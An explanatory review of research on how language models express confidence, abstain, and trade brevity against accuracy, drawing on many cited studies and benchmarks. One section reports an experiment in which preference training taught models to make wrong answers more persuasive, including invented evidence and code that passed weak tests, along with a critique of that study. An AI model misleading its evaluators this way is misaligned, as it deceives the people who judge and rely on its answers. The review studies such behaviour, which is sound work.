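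The results on Humanity's Last Exam support only part of that conclusion. Even with the threshold applied, all ten models had negative averages at these penalties, whereas always abstaining would have scored zero. The models' stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with an expected calibration error of 0.50. GPQA Diamond provides better evidence. GPT-5-mini's calibration error there was 0.09, and applying the threshold raised its average score over all penalties from 0.25 to 0.32.

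The two studies differ in several ways that could affect how often models abstain:

| | Kalai and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Short factual questions | Hard exam questions, science and school mathematics |
| Models | Four leading models | Ten models, several of them small versions |
| Rule in the prompt | The threshold and the reward for abstaining | The penalty, but not the threshold |
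| Also requested | Nothing further | A best answer and a confidence |
| Largest penalty | 9 | 100 |
| Effect on abstention | Rose in all cases but one | Almost none |

Wang and colleagues' models had to work out the threshold themselves, and being asked for their "best answer" may have encouraged them to answer. Describing the rule as a penalty probably isn't the main reason the results differed, because Kalai and colleagues tried that wording in a small test and got similar scores. The studies also used different models and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Still, the models in both studies answered far too often when errors were heavily penalized.

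Mohamadi and colleagues found the same thing in 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions. When wrong answers carried penalties from 1 to 100, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. The researchers infer that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. This inference is too strong as a general rule, because the models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the prompt, though not enough.

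A more direct criticism is that a rise in abstention doesn't necessarily show that a model is following the stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested open rubrics on 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding one line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

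Despite this apparent caution, the models hardly used the threshold. With the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires models to abstain more at a higher threshold. In the worst case, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 40% of the questions.

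The models may have been trying to follow the rule but lacked a good estimate of their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The model only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models still averaged only 0.04.

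Moon's models are small, and larger ones can do better. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But it abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was only 10%, so it didn't follow the rule closely. A model that abstains often can therefore be failing in a different way, by withholding answers it should give.

The open rubric for a penalty of 1 states a threshold and also reminds the model that it may abstain, so some of GPT-5's improvement from 0.05 to 0.18 may come from the reminder. But the reminder alone can't explain why abstention kept rising with the threshold in most cases. Moon recommends that anyone using open rubrics report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it answers.

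Open rubrics are still useful as tests when models respond to them weakly, because they are partly meant to expose that weakness. But adding a penalty to a prompt doesn't reliably stop current models from guessing, so developers may have to reward abstention during training.

A model that followed every stated penalty perfectly might still guess in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated confidence threshold are more realistic, because users rarely give one. Someone who asks about a safe dose of paracetamol doesn't specify a penalty for a wrong answer, so the model has to judge from the question that an error could be dangerous. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with hidden penalties, set separately for each kind of question, could measure this ability, but note that different harms are hard to quantify.

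They also describe their three categories of correct, wrong and abstaining as deliberately simple. The scheme has no separate category for a reply such as "Possibly 14 March 1871, but I'm not sure", which may be more useful than a bare date or "I don't know" to a reader who wants to look up the bridge's history.

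## Why human and learned judges reward certainty

Human raters and reward models both tend to rate answers lower for expressing doubt, so a reply such as "Possibly 14 March 1871, but I'm not sure" often does badly in preference training. Training on their ratings therefore makes a model express more confidence than it would after pretraining alone.

### The penalty for a hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured this penalty by having an openly available reward model score replies to questions about capital cities. Some replies were plain statements, some contained a hedge such as "I think it's", and some contained a strengthener such as "I'm 100% certain". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82, and replies with hedges −1.86.

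On average, this reward model scored plain answers, which don't comment on their own certainty, highest and hedged answers lowest. Under the standard formula for converting a score difference into a chance of winning, an average plain answer would beat an average hedged one 99.7% of the time and an average answer with a strengthener 96% of the time. Length bias can't explain this, because hedges and strengtheners both make an answer longer.

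As with length, a slight human preference against hedges in the training data became a large difference in the model's reward. Zhou and colleagues searched four of the reward model's training datasets and found hedges in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters therefore disliked hedges but didn't favor strengtheners. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

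The raters may have had good reasons for some of these choices. Unsure writers are more likely both to hedge and to be wrong, so a hedged text may have lost because of its content. This objection applies less to the reward model test because it used the same kind of question throughout. But that reward model, built on DeBERTa, is old, and newer ones may treat hedges differently.

Evidence from different stages of training also suggests that preference training makes models express more certainty. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3. The base and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges than strengtheners, while the preference-trained version used more strengtheners. Llama 2 changed in the same direction, although this comparison can't separate the effects of its later training stages.

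The researchers also tested nine assistants from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Across prompts that asked for explanations or levels of certainty, 20% of answers contained strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and 14% contained hedges. Answers with strengtheners were right more often than hedged answers (53% versus 32%), but were still wrong almost half the time.

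### Reward for a high confidence score

Reward models can favor certainty even when it is expressed only as a number at the end of an answer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference training, which used a reward model for one and DPO for the other. Both models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings covered much of the scale before preference training, but most were near the top afterwards.

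To find the cause, the researchers took pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each answer. They had reward models compare two copies of the same answer, one with a score from 0 to 3 and the other with a score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its pair. When the worse answer had the high score and the better answer had the low one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before.

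Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets seldom include confidence scores. A reward model may therefore never have learned to associate high confidence with good answers and low confidence with bad ones. One of their remedies is to train the reward model further on answers with random confidence scores attached, so that high confidence raises the reward for preferred answers and lowers it for rejected ones.

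Another remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. The system removes the confidence score s, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the reward model gives the answer a reward r. It then adjusts that reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of rewards) × (s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 2. An answer with a reward of 3 would get 3.8 if the model stated 90% confidence, but 2.4 if it stated 20%. An answer with a reward of 1 would get 0.2 at 90% confidence and 1.6 at 20%. The model gains from stating high confidence in above-average answers and low confidence in below-average ones.

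Both remedies lowered calibration error compared with ordinary preference training, with similar or better accuracy. For example, retraining the reward model reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE on grade-school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points. As a control, the researchers asked for confidence scores during training but kept the original reward model. Calibration was worse than with either remedy, which suggests that bias in the reward was at least partly responsible for the poor calibration.

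Neither remedy requires knowing which answers are correct. That makes them easy to apply, but they treat an answer that judges like as probably right. If a wrong answer is convincing enough to earn a high reward, both remedies still encourage the model to state it confidently.

### A model's confidence in its own answers

The chat format, which labels each piece of text as the user's message or the assistant's, can bias a model's judgment of how sure it is of its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated this effect from that of training by running the tuned versions of their six models with and without the labels. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without labels, and 0.22 for the tuned models with them, so training accounts for about five-sixths of the increase. The tuned models had been through all the later stages of training, so the comparison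 doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

The researchers suspected that a model trusts an answer more when the format presents it as the model's own. They gave each tuned model a multiple-choice question and one of the four options as an answer. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's. They then measured the model's confidence in that answer in three ways:

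- the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct
- a stated percentage
- one of seven ratings from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to evenly spaced numbers

The table shows how many percentage points of confidence the model gained when the same answer appeared as its own:

| Model | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal rating |
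|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Their headline figure of up to 26% is the average for verbal ratings, but the effect ranged from almost nothing to 46 points. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without answer options. With GPT-5.2, the three measures rose by 8, 11 and 22 points.

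Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. The researchers suggest that a model treats having written an answer as evidence that it was confident in it. This could be reasonable for an answer the model chose, but in the multiple-choice experiment, the researchers inserted all four options in turn, including those the model would have rejected.

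They propose using the bias to correct itself. To get a confidence score, a developer shows the model its own answer as though the user had supplied it, then asks how likely the answer is to be right. This requires no further training, and it lowered average ECE compared with the usual format by 10 points for the probability of "true", 18 for percentages and 26 for verbal ratings.

Some of this improvement comes simply from lower confidence overall. Only one of the four options is correct, so confidence should average 25% across them. It averaged 50% to 79%, depending on the measure, when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 34% to 61% when they appeared as the user's. Any method that lowered these averages would improve calibration, even if it didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally saw no clear difference in confidence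 between correct and incorrect options.

The method also needs a separate step that asks for confidence, and it leaves the wording of the original answer unchanged.

### What readers infer from wording and length

Readers tend to treat a statement without a hedge as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about little-known capitals, along with the opening words of an AI agent's reply. The participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of replies that opened with a strengthener such as "I'm certain", nearly 90% of plain replies, and only about 10% of hedged ones.

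Readers can use hedges well when the hedges match the model's accuracy. In a longer version of the game, participants saw complete answers, half of them wrong, and learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. When strengtheners came only with correct answers and hedges only with wrong ones, participants made the right choice 97% of the time.

A few confident errors had lasting effects. Another group saw 20 answers at first, five of which were wrong but worded with strengtheners. This group made the right choice 76% of the time in the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% in the later ones, although the wording was reliable again. A third group saw five correct answers with misplaced hedges, and its score recovered from 66% to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the results suggest that overconfidence does more lasting harm than excessive caution.

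Length also influences trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o were right. The models chose each answer before writing an explanation, so a longer explanation couldn't make the answer more accurate.

People who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Their judgments were also a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations, with three levels of each. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when accuracy did not improve.

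When the explanation opened with a phrase that matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The size of the overestimate may not carry over to ordinary use. The researchers chose to include many questions on which the models were unsure, and accuracy was only 50% to 63%, so participants who expected typical exam performance would have guessed too high. Most also lacked the expertise to check the answers. Neither point explains why longer explanations raised confidence, because that comparison was only between explanations.

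These findings are compatible with the earlier evidence that people caught the most errors in answers of medium length. Beyond that length, more text may mainly make an answer look better supported. For readers who can't check the answer at all, extra text of any length may only make it look better supported.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

If judges reward answers that seem right, training on their preferences could make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two models of 7 billion parameters. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for preference training with a reward model.)

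In the reading task, a model answered a two-option question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes or with one based on people's judgments of similar arguments. In the programming task, they imitated a hurried human judge by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem.

People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question, and the ten student programmers had ten. The table shows how much more often they approved an answer after training, in percentage points, and how often they accepted wrong answers:

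| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, but with the task-specific reward model, the readers' error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so neither group was making less effort.

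The untrained model's errors were often easy to spot because it argued for one option and then chose the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. One made-up passage included precise economic figures, which one reader cited as a reason to agree. The programs it wrote after training were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the human judges wrote.

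Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading experiment was a poor model of ordinary preference training. They examined the code and found that the model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story. By GPT-4o's assessment, between 86% and 88% of the truncated examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it.

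Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as its reward increased. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story made a large difference. They did not test the other reward model or repeat the study with human judges.

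Wen and colleagues replied to critics that they had limited the information intentionally, because real evaluators often work with incomplete evidence. Some do, but few developers would deliberately train a model on questions it had no way to answer. The original experiment is better evidence about judges who can't check an answer than about preference training in general. The same is true of the programming task, where the reward depended on only two easy tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

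### Advice that replaces "I don't know"

Readers outside a laboratory often can't check an answer either, or don't try. A friendly tone may make this worse. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree more often with its wrong answers. People kept relying on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Whether they used those tools depended mainly on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so.

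*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a similar experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar were more optimistic about verification tools, which they found could make users more skeptical. The two findings are compatible if such tools mainly help the people who choose to use them.

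A confident answer can also change whether people admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong. Participants could leave a question blank or write "I don't know", and both counted as choosing not to answer.

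The table shows how often participants declined to answer, both without and with access to AI advice. In three of the five experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Experiment | How advice appeared | No money at stake | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% → 6% | Not tested |
| 1b | Prepared, on request | 44% → 3% | Not tested |
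| 2 | Prepared, on request | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3 | Prepared, on request | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4 | Prepared, shown automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

Without money at stake, access to the advice lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must therefore have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than using the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. The 30 includes people who declined to answer, but even if they all rated their confidence at zero, the average for the rest would have been only about 36.

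Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that the AI would get wrong, so that relying on it wouldn't be sensible. The results therefore don't show how often people are misled in ordinary use, where much of the advice is correct and answering more questions may be a benefit. The participants also didn't choose between a hedged answer and a confident one, as raters do. But a rater who accepts a confident error this readily can't be expected to mark it down.

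Participants were somewhat more careful when money was at stake. They asked for advice less often, and when it was available they gave more correct answers. But they still answered far too often, since answering was worthwhile on average only above a 50% chance of being right, as on AA-Omniscience. In the third experiment, participants with AI advice and money at stake got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, losing about 36 cents over the six questions. Those without the advice lost about 3 cents, and anyone who wrote "I don't know" six times would have lost nothing.

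## Whether shorter answers are more often wrong

A short answer gives a reader less text to be misled by, but the missing text may include the sentence that would have prevented a mistake. The argument that brevity makes answers worse has three premises:

1. Some questions need a caveat or a correction, which takes extra words.
2. An instruction to be brief makes a model write fewer words.
3. The model cuts caveats and corrections before it cuts anything else.

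A test of this argument has to change answer length on purpose and measure the effect on errors. Comparing the long and short answers that models happen to write isn't enough, because a hard question may make a model both wordier and less accurate, as in verbosity compensation.

The result also depends on what counts as "more often wrong". A researcher can measure how many answers get the main point wrong, what share of claims are false, or how many false claims there are in total. A longer answer can contain more false claims even if the share stays the same. None of these measures detects a missing warning. For example, "up to 4 grams" is a true statement about a healthy adult's daily limit for paracetamol, even if the answer doesn't warn that some cold remedies also contain the drug.

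### Questions with false premises

Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, published evidence for the argument. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that include 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, based on satire from websites such as *The Onion* and from ironic forum posts. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party wins the elections. A sample wrong answer names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni.

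The researchers asked 17 models 430 of the questions with neutral instructions or none. They asked the other 446 with an instruction to be brief, which ranged from "in a concise manner" to "in a few words". Three AI judges then voted on whether each answer presented the satire as fact.

When instructed to be brief, Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted the satire 64% of the time, down from 84%, and GPT-4o did so 63% of the time, down from 74%. The drop was statistically significant for 11 of the 17 models, including all three Claude models tested. The other six, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Max, showed no clear effect.

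*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's announcement of the results, suggests that the models had too little room to explain. An effective rebuttal generally takes a longer explanation, so a model that has to be brief must either make something up or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question.

The scoring rules weaken this explanation. A model passed if it simply said it wasn't aware of the made-up event in the question, so the six-word reply "I know of no such plan" would have passed. Yet the models gave false answers more often when asked to be brief than they did under neutral instructions. A likelier explanation is that a request for brevity pushes a model to give the kind of answer requested, in this case the name of a country, and to leave out the correction even when there is room for it.

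The experiment can't confirm this directly because no question appeared under both kinds of instruction, so nobody can compare a model's brief and ordinary answers to the same question to see what the brief one left out. Harder questions in the brief group would also have made every model look worse, but six models showed no clear drop, so a large imbalance in difficulty is unlikely. The published scores also combine all the brevity instructions, so they don't show whether "concise" lowers scores as much as "in a few words".

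Giskard has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing, but it released its code and a public set of questions, so outsiders can repeat the work. Its funders also include Google DeepMind, the European Union and the French public bank Bpifrance. Another concern is that the judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) were also among the models tested, although taking a majority vote limits the influence of any one of them.

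All of these models are now old. A later edition, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), covers GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports little or no improvement over their predecessors in resisting hallucination. Models that write a reasoning chain were better at rejecting false claims that a user stated outright, but had no statistical advantage when the false claim was hidden in the premise of a question. Models were still accepting false premises at the end of 2025. The announcement gives no separate results for brevity instructions, so the size of the brevity effect in these models is unknown, as it is for their 2026 successors.

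### Problems with one correct answer

On some problems, brevity seems to make models much more accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with at least 70 billion by more than five percentage points. Hakim suspected that the large models were introducing mistakes by writing too much.

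A follow-up experiment tested seven models, four of them large, on those 115 problems. Compared with the usual prompts, prompts that asked for a brief response raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and shortened their median response from 197 tokens to 78. The three small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

The table shows the small models' lead on each benchmark, in percentage points. A negative number means the large models were ahead.

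| Type of problem | Number of problems | Lead with usual prompt | Lead with brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| Science and mathematics exams (MMLU-STEM) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

These gains are probably inflated, because Hakim chose the problems on which large models had done badly. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 problems right with each of two prompts, and its mistakes with one are unrelated to its mistakes with the other. Of the 20 problems it failed with the first prompt, it will get about 16 right with the second. A researcher who looked only at those 20 would see accuracy jump from 0% to 80%, although neither prompt is better overall. Hakim's selection was less extreme because it compared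 averages across many models, but it still biases the result in the same direction.

The choice of models made the effect larger. The four large models did worse on these problems than large models in general, partly because Hakim picked models that were more prone to writing too much. The paper therefore calls its reduction of the gap between large and small models an upper bound.

The experiment also left out the other 1,370 problems. If brevity made no difference on those, the large models' accuracy across all 1,485 would rise by only about 2 points (26.3 × 115 / 1,485). A loss of 2.2 points on the remaining problems would cancel the gain.

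The brief prompts changed the answer format as well as the length. The usual multiple-choice prompt gave the question followed by the word "Answer:", while the brief one asked for "just the letter" and one sentence of explanation. A program searched each response for the letter and marked the response wrong if it found none. A model that explained the right answer without naming a letter under the usual prompt could therefore score higher under the brief one without reasoning any better.

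In a manual check of 200 random responses, the program had read 98.5% correctly. At that rate, it would have misread about 700 of the 46,035 responses in the main experiment. Misread responses from large models would be especially common among the 115 problems, because each misreading makes the large models look worse.

The small models' lead in reading comprehension grew slightly under the brief prompt. Hakim suggests that these questions require a model to connect several sentences of a passage, so elaboration is useful. But the usual prompt already told the model to answer with only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason. The brief prompt therefore invited longer answers, and the result is weak evidence on whether brevity harms reading comprehension. The paper's appendix also lists a small but significant improvement on these questions, which is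 hard to reconcile with a wider gap.

Removing the explanation worked less well than shortening it. When a third prompt asked for only the final answer, the large models got 61.7% right and the small ones about 69.5%, both lower than with the brief prompt. None of the seven models wrote a separate reasoning chain, so they could work through a problem only in the visible answer, and cutting text from that answer could remove a useful step as well as a mistake. These prompts did not test shortening a hidden reasoning chain while leaving the answer alone.

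The experiment gives reason to doubt that brevity always makes models less accurate. But it can't show how much brevity helps, because of how the problems were selected and because the answer format also changed. A better test would use all 1,485 problems and add a prompt that sets the answer format without limiting length.

### False claims in longer answers

A biography contains many claims, so it can be mostly right and still include several errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths, from about 100 to 500 words. An automatic checker split each biography into separate claims and compared them with a Wikipedia page. If the page didn't support a claim, the checker searched Google, and it counted the claim as false if the search didn't support it either.

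Factual precision, the share of claims that are true, fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at about 500. It fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%, in descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus.

A drop of four points sounds minor, but the longer biography also contains many more claims. Suppose the 100-word version makes 10 claims and the 500-word version makes 50:

false claims in the short version = 10 × 5.5% ≈ 0.6

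false claims in the long version = 50 × 9.5% ≈ 4.8

If precision had stayed at 94.5%, the long version would still have contained about 2.8 false claims. Slightly more than half of the increase therefore comes from making more claims, and the rest from the additional claims being less reliable. If the errors were independent, 43% of the short biographies and 99% of the long ones would contain at least one error.

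The longer version also gives the reader about 36 more true claims, along with about 4 more false ones. Factual precision doesn't measure how much true information an answer contains, so a one-line biography that gave only a correct birthplace would score 100%.

The checker may account for part of the decline. It disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 11% of a sample of 786 claims, which is larger than the four-point drop. A constant error rate would not create a trend, but the rate may rise with length because longer biographies probably include more obscure facts, and the checker may wrongly count some of them as false when it can't find a source.

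Zhao and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the decline. One was that an early mistake leads to later ones. They made the first sentence of each biography false, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The rest of the biography was about as accurate after the false sentence (91.2%) as after the original (90.8%). In unaltered biographies, a false claim made an error in the next claim slightly more likely, but the effect didn't last.

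The researchers also tested whether a model becomes less accurate simply because it has already written a lot. They asked for a section on a person's early life followed by a 200-word section on their career. As the first section grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section barely changed, from 92.5% to 92.3%.

They favor the explanation that the model runs out of facts it knows well, which they call facts exhaustion. They compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words split equally between two, and combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each answer stuck to one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. Since the total length was the same, the difference must come from how much detail the model had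 to supply on each topic.

This evidence is indirect because the researchers couldn't see what GPT-4o knew, and they tested no other model. Still, it suggests that shortening a biography mainly removes the less reliable details. An ordinary biography has few caveats or corrections to lose, and the trade-off argument depends on brevity removing that kind of valuable text first.

### Adjusting for the length of the answer

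Another test of length uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, held the passages fixed for each of 50 questions and changed only the instruction about length. GPT-5.1 scored each answer for faithfulness, the share of its claims that the passages support, so a true claim that doesn't appear in the passages lowers the score.

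| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Faithfulness | Faithfulness adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No guidance on length | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Answer in detail with supporting facts | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Levy and colleagues found that concise answers scored 0.18 higher on faithfulness than detailed ones, but detailed answers scored higher after an adjustment for length. They conclude that concise answers did better only because they contained fewer claims to check. However, they adjusted for the number of tokens, not the number of claims, by estimating how faithfulness changes with the logarithm of answer length and removing that trend from the scores.

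Fewer claims alone can't explain a higher average share of supported claims. If every claim had an 82% chance of being supported, answers with three claims and answers with twenty would both average 0.82 for faithfulness, though the longer answers would contain more unsupported claims in total. Detailed answers scored lower because a larger share of their claims went beyond the passages.

The adjustment also removes the effect that a user would notice. The instruction to give detail made answers about six times as long as the concise ones. The adjusted score estimates how faithful detailed answers would be at a more typical length, but a user who asks for detail gets the long answer. The reversal suggests that asking for detail made answers no less faithful than their extra length would predict, but the length itself may still have made them less faithful.

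The unadjusted scores suggest that asking for detail is riskier than giving no guidance, but they don't show that asking for brevity helps. The answers written without guidance scored 0.04 higher than the concise ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 50 questions. Among the detailed answers, longer ones tended to be less faithful (a correlation of −0.46), but length had almost no correlation with faithfulness among the concise answers or those written without guidance (−0.06 for both).

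In another comparison, Levy and colleagues found that longer answers scored higher on faithfulness. One prompt asked for a single sentence and told the model not to explain or elaborate. The other told it to cite a supporting passage for each claim and to say so if the passages were insufficient. In a system that searched 100,000 documents, faithfulness was 0.613 with the single-sentence prompt and 0.774 with the citation prompt. The researchers attribute the higher score to the larger number of claims, which is the opposite of their explanation for the 50 questions.

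The purpose of the extra words may explain both results more simply. Asking a model for supporting facts encourages it to add claims, some of which the passages won't support. Asking for citations encourages it to stay close to the passages, and letting it say that they are insufficient gives it an alternative to guessing. This is still a hypothesis, because the two prompts differed in too many ways to isolate the cause.

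### When brevity helps and when it hurts

When a question asks for a single fact and contains no false premise, telling the model to be brief mostly removes filler. A reader who wants the capital of Australia loses nothing if the model replies "Canberra". If the model would have said Sydney, a shorter answer won't fix the error, although it may remove a few false details about Sydney.

Training a model to be brief may have different effects from prompting it to be brief. For example, the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested made their model less accurate on free-form factual questions. So results from prompting don't guarantee that a model trained to write less will be equally accurate.

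For biographies and other overviews, a lower word limit should reduce the number of false claims and slightly raise the share of claims that are true, but the text will cover less. A reader who will repeat the text without checking it may be better off with the short version, while someone who plans to verify each claim may prefer the longer one as a list of leads.

The effect of shorter answers is less clear for problems that require several steps. A model without a separate reasoning chain has to work through the steps in its answer, so asking for only the final answer can lower its accuracy. A brief explanation may be a good compromise, but the benefit is uncertain because Hakim tested it only on problems that had been difficult for large models.

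Brevity is riskiest when readers need information they didn't ask for. A model can answer a question about a nonexistent plan with just the name of a country, or one about paracetamol with just a number, and leave out the most important information, such as the fact that the plan doesn't exist or a safety warning. Phare provides evidence of this for questions with false premises. None of these experiments measured whether brevity instructions also remove safety warnings, so applying the result to medical advice is an inference.

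The wording of the instruction could reduce this risk. "Answer in one sentence" limits the length but doesn't specify what to keep. "Be brief, but correct any false assumption and mention any serious risk" prioritizes the correction and the warning. For paracetamol, a model could then answer "up to 4 grams a day, including any in cold remedies", which is seven words longer than "up to 4 grams".

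## Whether longer reasoning makes a model surer than it should be

A model can write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before giving a one-line answer. More reasoning could make its confidence more or less accurate. In the bridge example, where the best guess at the opening date has a 35% chance of being right, a longer chain might turn up a second plausible date, which should lower the model's confidence. Or it might only add reasons to believe the first date.

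### Why reasoning chains grow

Reasoning chains often get longer during reinforcement learning on checkable answers, even though the basic reward doesn't depend on length. Part of the cause is a detail of a popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, each consisting of a reasoning chain and an answer. GRPO compares the responses' rewards (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) within the group:

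advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight responses are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO then spreads the advantage over the response:

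push on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the response

Each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a wrong response of 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages short wrong responses more strongly than long ones, and the wrong responses that remain tend to be long. Among right responses, short ones get a larger positive push per token, so training favors them. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) points out that GRPO encourages longer outputs if it trains only on wrong responses and shorter outputs if it trains only on right ones.

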